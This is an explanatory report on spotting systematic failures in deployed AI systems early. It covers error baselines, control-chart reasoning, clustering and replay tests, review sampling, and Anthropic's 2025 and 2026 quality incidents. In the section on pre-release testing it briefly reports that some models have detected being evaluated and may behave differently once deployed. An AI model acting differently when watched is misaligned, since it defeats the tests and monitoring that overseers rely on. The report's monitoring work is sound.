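# Early Detection of Systematic Failures in Deployed AI Systems

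## What a systematic failure is and how it spreads

Companies and public bodies use AI systems to make or prepare large numbers of decisions, such as whether a card payment looks fraudulent, which benefit claims need a closer look, or what answer a customer gets. All such systems make some mistakes, and an operator who approves one accepts a certain rate of them. A systematic failure is different because a single cause, such as a faulty update, makes the system repeatedly get the same sort of case wrong until someone removes the cause. Early detection means noticing that these mistakes share a cause while there are still few of them.

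An imaginary program that reads due dates off suppliers' invoices can illustrate the basic terms. The *ground truth* is the correct answer against which people judge an output, here the date printed on the invoice. Operators often learn it late or never; in this case, they might learn it only when an unpaid supplier calls. The *baseline error rate* is the share of outputs that are wrong when the system works as it did when it was approved. If the program misread one invoice in a hundred at that time, the baseline is 1%. An *isolated error* is a wrong output that shares no cause with any errors above the baseline rate, such as a 7 read as a 1 because of a coffee stain.

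A *systematic failure* is a set of wrong outputs that have one cause and will recur whenever its conditions recur. Suppose an update makes an invoice-processing program read dates in the American order, month first, wherever it can. The program will then read 5/4 as May 4 instead of 5 April on every British invoice with that date. A *slice* is any definable part of the traffic, such as one region, document type, software version or user group, and the affected slice here is British invoices. The program still reads most of their dates correctly, because a date like 25/4 is not valid in the American order and the program falls back on the British one. Only 132 days of the year can be misread. A single cause can easily leave a slice partly right in this way, which makes the failure harder to spot.

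### The running example

The report uses one invented example from here on. A system makes 100,000 decisions a day and normally gets 1% of them, or 1,000, wrong. After an update, the error rate jumps from 1% to 30% in one slice of 2,000 cases a day and stays at 1% in the other 98,000.

98,000 × 0.01 + 2,000 × 0.30 = 980 + 600 = 1,580 wrong decisions a day

1,580 ÷ 100,000 = 1.58%

The slice used to produce 20 wrong decisions a day and now produces 600, so the update adds 580. In general, if a slice makes up a share *s* of the traffic and its error rate rises from *b* to *f*, the overall error rate rises by *s* × (*f* − *b*), which here is 0.02 × 0.29 = 0.0058. Because the slice is small, a thirtyfold rise in its error rate raises the overall rate by only 0.58 percentage points.

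Staff review 500 randomly chosen decisions a day at $2 each. The daily sample contains an average of five wrong decisions before the update and about eight after it, and either number could occur on an ordinary day. Each wrong decision costs $50, and failures of this kind start twice a year.

### Why software repeats its mistakes

If 100 clerks did the same work, each handling 1,000 cases a day, about 20 of each clerk's cases would come from the slice. A clerk who misunderstood those cases could get at most about 20 wrong a day, and other clerks would probably handle theirs differently. Software applies the same procedure to all 2,000 cases in the slice, so one mistake in that procedure could affect all of them.

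In an interview with Frueh (2022), *Try to design an approach to making a judgment*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman described giving identical insurance cases to a large number of underwriters and asking each to set a premium. Executives typically expected two underwriters to differ by about 10%, but the actual figure was closer to 50%. Kahneman called this scatter noise and counted its absence among the main advantages of algorithms, since an algorithm always gives the same answer to the same problem. When that answer is wrong, however, the algorithm repeats the error. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a paper on forecasting with AI, starts from the fact that independent errors partly cancel when many judgments are added or averaged, whereas correlated errors accumulate.

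This contrast is only a tendency. Clerks who work from the same faulty manual will also make the same mistakes. And Kahneman's description fits a fixed formula better than it fits a large language model, which usually picks each next word partly by chance and can answer the same question in two ways. In such a system, the raised probability of a mistake repeats, like the 30% in the running example. Language models' answers still vary less than people's do. *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (2025) reports that agents built on these models converged on rational, profit-maximizing choices where human decisions varied, and that different wording and worked examples made the agents more human-like but did not reproduce the full range of human decisions.

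Kahneman also argued that bias is easier to see in an algorithm, because no noise hides it. That holds once someone has grouped the relevant cases together. In mixed traffic, isolated errors elsewhere hide the bias, and the running example has 980 of these errors a day.

A failure can also spread beyond one organization. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) examines cases where several decision-makers, such as banks approving loans or employers screening applicants, rely on the same model. If three lenders each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants independently, all three reject only one good applicant in a thousand. If they all use one model that treats an applicant identically each time, all three reject one in ten. Good applicants who are rejected then gain little by applying elsewhere, and each lender sees only its own third of the wrongful rejections.

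### Where new failures come from

Some failures begin with a deliberate change to the model or to its prompt, the standing instructions that accompany each request. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a case from April 2026. To shorten answers in Claude Code, its programming assistant, the company added a line to the prompt that limited final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Anthropic released the change on April 16, after several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. A broader set of tests, run later, showed a 3% drop on one of them, and Anthropic removed the line on April 20.

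Faults in the serving infrastructure, the machines and software that run a model, can degrade answers even when the model itself hasn't changed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a routing error that began on August 5, 2025 and sent 0.8% of requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. A routine change to load balancing on August 29 increased the misrouting, which affected 16% of requests in the worst hour, on August 31. The routing was also "sticky", so a user whose first message went to the wrong server was likely to have later messages sent there too. As a result, some users got a series of poor answers while others noticed nothing.

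It is hard to say how common such technical causes are. In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) classified severe incidents at Microsoft between June 2020 and February 2024 and traced 27.2% to infrastructure, 24.5% to configuration and 21.5% to code bugs. The rest came from customer misuse and operator mistakes. But most of the incidents were slowdowns or failed deployments. Only 14.5% involved either a malfunctioning content filter or a bad answer returned without an error message. The classification also has no category for a changed model or a change in incoming cases, so it can't be used to rank the sources discussed here.

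A broken data feed and a real change in the incoming cases can look identical at first. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of an online shop that uses a model to predict which customers will leave. The logs suddenly show fewer page visits by younger users. A marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers may have temporarily skewed the traffic, which is harmless. A competitor's flash sale may have changed how younger customers behave, in which case the model needs retraining. Or someone may have changed the data format without notice, leaving the model to read stale or corrupt values. In that case the feed needs repair, and retraining would be a mistake. An alert on page visits doesn't show which of these happened, so the engineer has to check error logs, the marketing calendar and market news.

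Data drift is a change in P(*X*), the mix of inputs *X*, and may do no harm. Concept drift is a change in P(*Y* | *X*), the correct answer *Y* for a given input, and usually does harm, even when the inputs look ordinary. Neither term properly covers a broken feed, where the recorded *X* no longer describes the customer. For that reason, *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 studies, treats wrong formats, missing values and corrupted data as a separate group of faults.

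Finally, a rule can be wrong from the first day. In his interview with Frueh, Kahneman gave the example of an attempt to predict crime by area using arrests as the measure of crime. Arrests are racially biased, so the predictions are too, and the cause lies in how people defined the problem. Methods that look for a change can't find this kind of failure, because it was there from the start. If the slice in the running example had stood at 30% since approval, the baseline would have been 1.58% and the daily chart would have stayed flat. In the arrests case, even checking the predictions against later arrests may not reveal the failure, because those arrests have the same bias and the predictions may score well. Finding such a failure takes a standard from outside the system, such as a legal rule, an independent review or the objections of the people concerned.

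### Why testing before release is not enough

Testing before release catches many faults but misses others. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al.), published in March 2026 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as NIST AI 800-4, points out that most tests take place in controlled settings, which cannot reproduce the variety of real use. The same input can also produce different outputs, so passing a test once is weak evidence that a system is reliable. Some models have detected that they were being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently once deployed.

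Anthropic's account of Claude Code describes another fault that got through testing. On March 26 the company released a change meant to clear the assistant's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug caused the reasoning to be cleared on every later turn as well, which made the assistant forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed human and automated code review, several kinds of automated tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug affected only sessions that had sat idle, which the tests had evidently not covered, and two unrelated changes made it harder to reproduce.

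If testing leaves such gaps, monitoring has to fill them, but Rao and colleagues conclude in the NIST document that best practices, validated methods and even a common terminology for monitoring are still "nascent". The specific gaps they list include how to set a performance baseline and how far a system may stray from it before someone acts. They also mention the lack of good ground truth and the difficulty of detecting drift. The document draws on three workshops in April and May 2025 and on a literature review that grew from 23 papers to 87. The workshops included 33 federal specialists, 26 outside experts and 157 members of a NIST consortium. These counts add up to 216, although the document also gives a total of "over 250". Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements and excerpts from the papers by theme.

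This catalog of what practitioners say and write is good evidence that they lack agreed methods. It provides very little evidence about whether any particular method works, because nobody in the exercise measured one. According to the document, useful research may exist outside AI under other names. This is plainly true of alarm rules, which statisticians worked out for factories decades ago.

### From onset to repair

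A failure's timeline has six points: onset, first visible trace, alarm, confirmation, stop and look-back. Strictly, detection delay is only the time from onset to alarm, but the harm continues after the alarm. The table illustrates each interval with Anthropic's 2025 routing error, whose dates are unusually complete.

| Interval | What takes up the time | Routing error, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Onset to first visible trace | Failing cases must arrive, and some sign of the mistake must surface | A few days at most: onset August 5, first user reports in early August |
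| First trace to alarm | Signs must pile up until they stand out from normal variation | About three weeks: investigation opened by late August |
| Alarm to confirmation | Staff check that the alarm is real and look for the cause | Between late August and September 4 |
| Confirmation to stop | Staff switch off, undo or repair the faulty part everywhere it runs | Fix deployed September 4, complete on all platforms by September 18 |
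| Stop to end of look-back | Staff find and correct the decisions already made | None reported |

Of the 44 days from onset to the last repair, roughly half passed before scattered complaints stood out from the usual ones, and deploying the finished fix to every platform took up to two weeks. Duration is a crude measure of harm, though, because the error affected under 1% of requests for most of August and then 16% in a single hour.

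Chen and colleagues found that generative AI incidents at Microsoft took about 1.7 times as long to mitigate as incidents in other services (the company withheld the actual durations). People, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of the AI incidents, compared with 13.7% of the others. Incidents reported by people took longer to resolve, partly because monitors' reports often include a link to repair instructions. Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, so immature products may account for part of the gap.

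These moments do not always come in the same order. Anthropic suspected that a second fault, in the step that selects each next word, had also affected Sonnet 4. It could not reproduce the fault there but undid the change anyway. Undoing a change before confirming a fault shortens the harm by the time confirmation would take, but risks removing a change that was fine.

In the running example, the update causes 580 wrong decisions a day until the stop. It causes none after that, but the people already affected stay wrongly treated until the look-back reaches them. If the stop comes ten days after onset, 6,000 of the 20,000 decisions in the slice are wrong, 5,800 of them because of the update. Staff who know which slice failed have to review only those 20,000 decisions, instead of the million they would have to review if they knew only that something went wrong.

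## Telling a repeated failure from isolated errors

Repair and look-back can begin only after someone decides that several wrong outputs share a cause. Manufacturers faced the same decision a century ago. In *Economic Control of Quality of Manufactured Product*, Shewhart (1931), who worked at Bell Telephone Laboratories, asked readers to write the letter *a* repeatedly. One person's letters are never identical, but they vary within a recognizable range. They differ because of rough paper, uneven pencil lead and other influences nobody could list. Shewhart called such unknown influences chance causes. He called a cause assignable if it lay outside that steady background and an engineer could find and remove it.

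The usual terms today are *common cause* and *special cause*, which the statistician W. Edwards Deming used. *Some Statistical Logic in the Management of Quality* (Deming, 1971) describes common causes as faults of the system that affect all workers alike, such as poor light or unsuitable raw material. Special causes affect one worker or one machine. In the running example, the 1% baseline comes from common causes, and the jump to 30% in one slice has a special cause.

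*Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) applies the distinction to a hypothetical hospital program that forecasts blood pressure. Blood pressure fluctuates, so the manufacturer might promise only that 95% of forecasts will fall within 5 mmHg of the measured value. Misses within that promise are common-cause variation. If the hospital then adopts new guidelines for treating low blood pressure, they change how a patient's medication relates to later blood pressure, and the extra misses have a special cause. A special cause can affect a single observation or persist. A new systematic failure is a persistent special cause, and staff usually can't detect it by looking at observations one at a time.

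How far a defect rate can stray from its average by chance depends on how many items were inspected. Shewhart tabulated a year of monthly inspections for two telephone products, each about 1% defective on average. Inspectors found 15 defects among 498 items of one product in May, and 3 among 99 items of the other in February. Both rates are 3.0%, but only the May result fell outside the limits Shewhart drew from past experience. At the yearly averages, the May batch should have contained 5.4 defects, and chance would produce 15 or more about 0.05% of the time. The February batch should have contained 0.9, and chance would produce 3 or more about 7% of the time.

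Shewhart thought that only experience could justify such limits, and he gave an example. Engineers measured the electrical resistance of a new insulating material 204 times, and several averages of four successive measurements fell outside the limits. They found several causes and removed them, after which every average in a new series fell inside. Considerable further work found no other causes. This is a single case chosen by the method's inventor, but it tests the limits both when some averages fall outside them and when none do.

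### Two opposite mistakes

Deming said that one of the most serious mistakes of administration is to treat ordinary variation as if it had a special cause, or the reverse. He described a skilled worker who printed the figures on dials for the output of 100 colleagues. The plant manager insisted that every dial she spoiled could have been a good one. He was right about each dial, but her weekly count of spoiled dials varied no more than expected by chance, so she could not lower it unless the way of doing the job changed. A team that rewrites an AI system's prompt after every isolated error makes the manager's mistake, and each rewrite may cause a new failure.

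The opposite mistake is to dismiss a real failure as noise and do nothing. A manager could avoid chasing noise by never reacting, or avoid missing failures by reacting to everything. Lean Blog's *Two Kinds of Mistakes* (2025) relates Deming's point that nobody can avoid both mistakes all the time. Shewhart designed his limits to keep their combined cost low.

In the running example, if staff investigate whenever a day's review finds 8 or more errors, they will investigate on 13% of normal days and 53% of days after the update. If they wait for 12 errors, they will investigate on only about one normal day in 180, but they will catch the failure on only 10% of the days when it is active. Combining several days' reviews improves both rates, as the section on alarm rules explains. A single day's review also contains more information than the number of errors.

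### The clustering test

In a clustering test, staff check whether wrong outputs fall together in one slice more often than chance would put them there. Suppose that the first review after the update finds 8 errors where the baseline predicts 5. Chance alone produces 8 or more on about 13% of normal days, so the total is weak evidence. But 3 of the 8 errors come from the slice, which makes up 2% of the traffic. The baseline predicts

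500 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.1 errors from the slice

The Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare independent events, then gives the chance of at least 3:

1 − *e*^(−0.1) × (1 + 0.1 + 0.1²/2) ≈ 0.00015

That is about 1.5 times in 10,000. Staff who look only at the review's total would see little cause for concern, but the errors in the slice are an almost certain sign of a problem. This sign won't appear every day. After the update, a day's review contains an average of 3 errors from the slice, but it contains 3 or more on only 58% of days and none on 5%, so one day without errors doesn't show that the system is working properly.

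The calculation depends on the slice's own baseline. If the slice consists of handwritten forms, and the system has always got 10% of those wrong, the expected number of errors is 1, and 3 or more would occur by chance about 8% of the time. Staff who don't trust the baseline can instead start from the total of 8 errors and calculate how often 3 or more would fall by chance in a slice with 2% of the traffic. That would happen about 4 times in 10,000 if the slice is normally no harder than the rest. This second calculation also distinguishes a local failure from a general decline, which would raise the total number of errors without concentrating them in one slice.

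These figures apply only if staff chose the slice before looking at the data. A search through many slices will turn up some clusters by chance, so its results need a correction for the number of slices searched.

### The replay test

A replay starts from one wrong output. Staff run the same input several more times and count how often the error returns, which shows whether it is reproducible. They then change details that shouldn't matter and count again to see how widely the error occurs. For the invoice program that reads 5/4 as May 4, staff would run the same invoice again, then change the supplier's name and the amount, then change the date to 6/4 and 7/4. If the error returns every time but disappears once someone cleans a coffee stain off the scan, it may well be isolated. If it persists through all these changes and disappears only when the date is 25/4, which can't be read month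 first, many invoices share its cause.

Running the same input again once is usually enough to tell whether a deterministic program's failure will recur. A language model's output is partly random, so it may answer correctly the second time even though the fault is still there. If an input fails 30% of the time, there is a 17% chance (0.7⁵) that five repeats will all succeed. Staff need nine repeats to have at least a 95% chance of seeing the error again. A single failure among the repeats also proves little, since an input that fails only 1% of the time has a nearly 10% chance of failing at least once in ten repeats. Three failures in ten would be strong evidence against a 1% rate, because chance would produce them in only about one in 10,000 sets of ten repeats. These counts should exclude the original failure, since staff chose the case because it had failed.

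Running each case several times also shows whether the slice's 30% failure rate comes from every case failing 30% of the time or from 30% of the cases failing every time, as with the ambiguous dates. Reviewers who see each case only once can't tell the two apart.

A high return rate may only mean that the input is hard. Staff can check this by replaying the input on the version that ran before the update. Suppose the new version fails in 4 of 10 runs and the old version fails in none of 10. If both versions were equally likely to fail, there would be about a 4% chance that all four failures came from the new one, which leaves some doubt. With 8 failures in 20 runs against none in 20, that chance drops below 0.2%.

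Setting the model's *temperature* to zero removes the randomness by making it choose the most probable word each time. Repeats are then easier to compare, but staff are no longer testing the system that users used. Hardware can also affect the result. One of Anthropic's 2025 bugs, described below, came and went depending on which operations ran before and after it and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic's short program for reproducing the bug gave correct results on ordinary processors, so a correct result on a developer's machine would not have been evidence that the live service was working properly.

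### The common-cause test

In a common-cause test, staff record the software version, hardware, data source and time for every wrong case and for a set of correct cases. They then look for something that the wrong cases share and the correct ones mostly don't. Despite the test's name, Deming would have called such a shared fault a special cause.

Error rates can't be calculated without counting the correct outputs as well as the wrong ones. Deming recalled a plant that recorded how many defective items each worker had produced in a month, but not how many items each had made in total. The same omission can mislead people who run AI systems. If version 2 of a system handles 95% of the traffic, all 8 wrong outputs would come from it by chance 66% of the time. If it handles 20%, that would happen by chance fewer than 3 times in a million.

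In the running example, the new version makes every decision after the update, so staff can't compare the two versions on the same day. They have to compare the slice's errors before and after the update. If the incoming cases changed on the same date, that would look like a fault in the update. Staff can tell the two explanations apart by replaying old cases on the new version.

Feng and colleagues recommend a cause-and-effect diagram, a standard tool of hospital quality work, so that investigators don't check only the causes that come to mind first. The drop in performance goes at the head, and the branches group the possible causes: a change in the inputs, a change in how common each outcome is, or a change in the relationship between the two. They also advise the people who monitor a hospital's AI to subscribe to the hospital's mailing lists, so they hear of policy changes in advance.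 A dated list of changes makes the comparison by time useful.

### Errors that are not independent

The probabilities above assume that one error doesn't make another more likely. Real errors often come in bunches, because the same user keeps asking about the same difficult document or a session goes wrong and stays wrong. The resulting extra variation, called *overdispersion*, makes simple tests overstate the evidence of a repeated failure.

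Suppose errors in the slice always came in groups of three, with each group from a single session, and staff reviewed whole sessions. An average of 0.1 errors would then mean an average of 0.033 groups, and at least one group would appear by chance 3.3% of the time. That is over 200 times as often as the 1.5 in 10,000 calculated for independent errors.

The general correction is short. If a sample of *n* outputs comes in sessions of *m* outputs each, and ρ measures how strongly errors within a session go together (0 for not at all, 1 for completely), the sample is worth about

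*n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ)

independent outputs. For 500 outputs in sessions of ten with ρ = 0.5, that is 500 ÷ 5.5, or about 91.

This problem is much smaller in a random sample of individual decisions. Staff in the running example review one decision in 200, so they will rarely draw three from the same session. But random sampling doesn't remove differences between days. If the true error rate on normal days varies around 1% with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, for example because Mondays bring harder cases, a count of 12 or more errors will occur on roughly one normal day in 50 instead of one in 180.

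Deming (1975), in *On Probability As a Basis For Action*, warned that standard errors and confidence intervals are fit to summarize results only when the observations are independent and free of patterns, and that investigators have to demonstrate this with simple plots. He added that an average stays the same if two observations swap places, so it doesn't show their order. An AI operator can run a similar check by listing errors in order of time, with the user and session beside each one. If the errors come in bunches, the easy remedy is to count affected users or sessions instead of wrong outputs.

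Twenty bad answers in one session may count as a single observation in a statistical test, but they still deserve attention because they suggest that the fault comes from something that lasts as long as the session.

### When one case is enough

A single error can be enough to identify a repeated failure if its cause is known. If an engineer traces one misread invoice to a line of code that tries reading dates with the month first, nobody needs to wait for a second invoice. The code applies to every British invoice with an ambiguous date, and the engineer can list the affected dates in advance. Statistics are a substitute for knowing the cause, so IHI, an American health-care institute, goes too far when it describes Shewhart's charts as the only way to tell common from special causes.

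Willison (2026) singled out on his blog a Claude Code bug that kept clearing the assistant's old reasoning. This was a repeated failure, since anyone who had traced the bug's logic in one session could have predicted the same failure in every other session left idle for more than an hour.

A single case is enough to identify a repeated failure only if the engineer knows that the traced logic caused the error and when the same logic runs. Engineers can seldom trace an error this way in a learned model, because no readable line in it corresponds to "month first", so staff have to replay variants of the case instead. Even in ordinary code, the trace can be wrong or incomplete, as Anthropic found in 2025.

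### Anthropic's three overlapping bugs

Between August 5 and mid-September 2025, three infrastructure bugs degraded answers from Anthropic's Claude models. The first was the routing error described in the previous section. It initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, and after a load-balancing change it affected 16% in the worst hour. Two more bugs overlapped with it from August 25.

| Bug | Start | Models affected | Effect | Fix or rollback |
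|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | August 5 | Sonnet 4 | Worse answers from servers meant for very long inputs | From September 4 |
| Output corruption | August 25 | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until August 28, Sonnet 4 until September 2 | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, obvious syntax errors in code | September 2 |
| Compiler bug | August 25 or 26 (Anthropic gives both) | Haiku 3.5, possibly some of Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | The most probable next word sometimes dropped out | September 4 for Haiku 3.5, September 12 for Opus 3 |

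The compiler bug affected how Claude chooses each word. Claude calculates a probability for each possible next word, discards the unlikely ones and picks at random from the rest. In December 2024 Anthropic noticed that on Google's TPU chips the most probable word sometimes disappeared when the temperature was zero, and it added a workaround. Engineers later found that parts of the calculation ran at different numerical precision and so ranked different words highest. In August 2025 they rewrote the code to fix the mismatch and removed the workaround, believing they had solved the root cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a second fault, in a fast approximate method for finding the most probable words. This method sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

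The first complaints took about three weeks to stand out from the normal variation in feedback. About 30% of the Claude Code users who made requests in the period had at least one message misrouted, and sticky routing tended to keep them on the wrong server. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock service but affected less than 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI.

Anthropic's benchmarks, spot checks and small canary releases missed the problem. Anthropic says this was partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, so a damaged answer could still pass, and partly because the company relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Its privacy rules also limited when engineers could read conversations, especially ones that users had not submitted as feedback. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing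 change, which looked routine.

Anthropic diagnosed the problem in stages. On September 9, it listed two bugs in its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), and promised to keep looking into complaints about Opus 4.1. Its September 17 postmortem listed three bugs.

Anthropic doesn't say which check would have separated the bugs sooner, so the following is inference. The common-cause test looks the most promising, because the bugs differed in model, platform, server type and starting date. Suppose misrouted requests drew ten times as many complaints as others (an invented figure). In early August, when 0.8% of requests were misrouted, total complaints would have risen by only 7%, which is easy to mistake for normal variation. But about 15 of every 200 complaints would have come from short requests on long-input servers, compared with fewer than 2 expected from their share of traffic.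 Engineers could have made that comparison from request lengths and server names, without reading anyone's conversation. They would have had to count each user once to allow for the sticky routing.

The clustering test would have worked well for the output corruption. Thai characters almost never belong in the answer to an English question, so a handful of cases would have stood out, and a program could have counted them. Anthropic has since added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

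Replay would have helped less. Sending the same prompts to both kinds of server could have exposed the routing error, but only with tasks on which the wrong server did measurably worse, and the existing evaluations weren't sensitive enough to detect the difference. For the compiler bug, repeated prompts would have given inconsistent results. A better check would have compared the words selected by the fast method with those selected by an exact one. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* quotes a related criticism from Mike Hearn, who said that Anthropic's published test for the bug only printed its results and that the company seemed to be relying on more evaluations instead of unit tests, which are small automatic checks of individual pieces of code. He was judging from the code that Anthropic chose to publish.

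Similar confusion arose in March and April 2026. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that three unrelated changes to Claude Code each affected a different portion of traffic on its own schedule, and that users described very different symptoms depending on when they used it and which features they relied on. Neither the model's weights nor the API, through which other companies' software reaches the model, was at fault. Running the same tasks through Claude Code and directly through the API would probably have shown early on that the problem was in the product and not the model, though it would not have separated the three changes.

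## Choosing which decisions to review, and how many

Someone has to find a few wrong outputs before staff can test whether the errors share a cause. Most operators can't check every output, so which errors they find depends on how many decisions they review and how they choose them. According to Rao and colleagues, the field's open questions include how often to monitor and how to balance automated monitoring against human checks.

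### How many reviews it takes to see a failure

Suppose a share *p* of all decisions are errors of one particular kind, and staff review *n* decisions picked at random. Each review misses the failure with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them miss it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of seeing at least one such error is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

In the running example, the failing slice produces 600 wrong decisions among 100,000, so *p* is 0.006. With 500 reviews a day, the chance is

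1 − 0.994^500 ≈ 0.95

Staff will probably see one of the slice's errors on the first day, but they may not recognize a pattern unless someone traces that error's cause. The same day's sample contains about five errors from the rest of the traffic, and even before the update, nearly one daily sample in ten included an error from the slice.

Rarer failures take much longer to find. If a failure affects 1 decision in 10,000, staff need to review about 30,000 decisions for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At 500 reviews a day that takes 60 days, during which the system makes about 600 wrong decisions. The average wait is 10,000 reviews, or 20 days, but the operator could wait much longer.

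The same formula also gives an upper bound on the error rate when a sample contains no errors. If staff find no errors of some kind in *n* random reviews, the highest rate that would still produce this result 5% of the time is the solution of (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. For small *p*, this is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This gives the *rule of three*, which is that if *n* random reviews find no failures, the rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. If a day's 500 reviews find none, the rate is below about 0.6% with the same confidence, but the system could still be making almost 600 wrong decisions a day.

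The approximation works for samples of more than about 30. Only about ten of the 500 daily reviews come from the slice, which is too few, and the exact bound after ten clean reviews is 26%. An operator who reports no errors this week in a small region or document type should also report how many of its cases reviewers checked.

Estimating how often a rare failure occurs takes far more reviews than seeing it once. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) considers a language model that fails once in 100,000 attempts. By the rule of three, 300,000 random attempts give a 95% chance of at least one failure. Estimating the failure rate with a standard error of a tenth of the rate takes 10 million attempts. The paper proposes concentrating tests on the kinds of input where the model tends to fail. Operators can similarly concentrate their reviews of live traffic, although they can choose only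 among the decisions that arrive.

### Ways of choosing the sample

In a *uniform random* sample, every decision has the same chance of review. Staff don't need a theory about where the errors are, and the share of errors in the sample is an unbiased estimate of the share in the traffic. However, small slices of the traffic get few reviews. The sample also has to be random in practice. If staff review the first 500 decisions of the morning, they will never see a fault that occurs only at night.

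*Stratified* sampling sets a number of reviews for each slice. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) warn in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* that average performance figures can hide a decline in particular groups of patients. If staff in the running example gave the failing slice 100 of their 500 reviews, they would expect one error there on a normal day and 30 after the update, an obvious increase. But they would have to choose that slice beforehand. If the traffic consisted of 50 slices of this size and staff divided the reviews equally, each slice would get ten, the same as a uniform sample gives on average. Stratifying also doesn't help detect a failure that doesn't match any defined slice, such as one affecting only ambiguous dates.

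Staff can also weight the sample by possible harm, so that a $5,000 refund is 100 times as likely to be reviewed as a $50 one. This suits an operator who mainly fears large individual losses, but it tends to miss faults that take a small amount of money from each of many people.

Another approach is to review the decisions in which the system reports the least confidence. This finds many errors per review when low confidence goes with mistakes, but it misses the cases where the system is confidently wrong. The invoice program, for example, can misread 5/4 as May 4 with high confidence because May 4 is a valid date. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested such methods on language models answering financial questions. With enough reviewers to check 20% of answers, methods based on the models' outputs caught 7–25% of the confidently wrong ones. Checking a random 20% would have caught about 20% of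 them, so these methods ranged from much worse than random selection to slightly better. Probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, caught 26–40%, but a company that uses someone else's model through an API usually can't run them.

Some operators instead run two models, or two versions of one model, and review the cases where the answers differ. In the running example, comparing the new version with the old one would expose most of the new errors immediately. But this method misses mistakes that both models share. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) describes a related method for labeling in online retail, where a language model can either answer directly or reason first. The router estimates which cases neither approach handles reliably and sends those to a limited pool of human reviewers. If it wrongly estimates that a group of cases will be handled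 reliably, the reviewers don't see them, so their corrections won't reveal the mistake.

### Recovering the true rate from a targeted sample

A targeted sample contains too many errors to represent the traffic. Suppose staff give the failing slice 100 reviews and everything else 400, and find 30 errors in the slice and 4 elsewhere. The raw error rate is 34 ÷ 500, or 6.8%, more than four times the true figure. To correct it, staff count each error as the number of decisions that it stands for. They reviewed one in 20 of the slice's 2,000 decisions and one in 245 of the other 98,000:

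30 × 20 + 4 × 245 = 600 + 980 = 1,580 wrong decisions, or 1.58%

Each multiplier is one divided by the decision's chance of review, which is called an *inverse-probability weight*. These weights work as long as every decision's chance of review is known and above zero. A wrong decision with a 1-in-20 chance of review counts as 20 if it is reviewed and zero if it isn't, so on average it adds exactly one to the total.

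This design mainly improves the estimate for the slice. The standard error of the slice's error rate falls from about 14 percentage points to under 5, while that of the overall rate falls only from 0.56 to 0.50. On normal days, the estimate of the overall rate is slightly less precise than with a uniform sample, because fewer reviews cover the bulk of the traffic.

*Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (2026) gives a rule, from earlier work by Zrnic and Candès, for estimating the overall rate as precisely as possible. Each case's chance of review should be proportional to the expected size of the prediction error, measured as a root mean square. For decisions that are simply right or wrong, that is the square root of the chance of being wrong. A decision with a 30% chance of error should therefore be about 5.5 times as likely to be reviewed as one with a 1% chance. This would give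 the failing slice about 50 of the 500 reviews, but nobody knows the 30% in advance.

The best production evidence comes from Pinterest, where a system has run daily for over a year to estimate what share of views go to posts that break a given policy. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes this system. A post's chance of selection rises with its views and with a risk score from the company's safety models, and a small added constant keeps every post's chance above zero. Compared with sampling by views alone, using the risk score raised the share of violating posts in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11 in three policy areas.

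Dobi and colleagues also simulated the risk score becoming less predictive. The confidence intervals widened by 27% under moderate deterioration and 63% under severe deterioration, but the estimates stayed within 0.3% of the true rate on average. Relying too heavily on the score also widened the interval. When they raised the score to the fourth power, the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with the ordinary score, because a few posts with tiny chances of selection carried very large weights.

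Pinterest samples users' posts, not the outputs of an AI system, and has kept its absolute figures confidential. The weighting works the same way for posts and AI outputs, but the large gain in efficiency may not carry over. Pinterest's scores come from models built to recognize known kinds of violation, and there may be no score that predicts a new systematic failure.

### Why some reviews must stay random

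Weighting can correct for decisions having a small chance of review, but not for their having no chance. If staff review only the 500 decisions the model is least confident about each day, no weighting of those 500 can reveal the error rate among the other 99,500. *Counting Under Disagreement* (2026), which studies human review of administrative texts that AI readers interpret differently, makes this point about any fixed rule such as "most uncertain first". An operator who follows such a rule has to use the model's own predictions for the unreviewed decisions, and inherits any bias in them. The paper adds that allocating reviews by predicted error underestimates the need for review where the model is confidently wrong.

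*Pro-Active Inference* (2026) describes a method that picks cases one at a time and updates the targeting as labels come in. It shows that the estimate remains unbiased if, at every step, each case not yet picked keeps at least some fixed fraction of the chance it would have in a uniform draw. An operator can meet a one-fifth minimum by choosing 100 of the 500 daily reviews at random and targeting the other 400.

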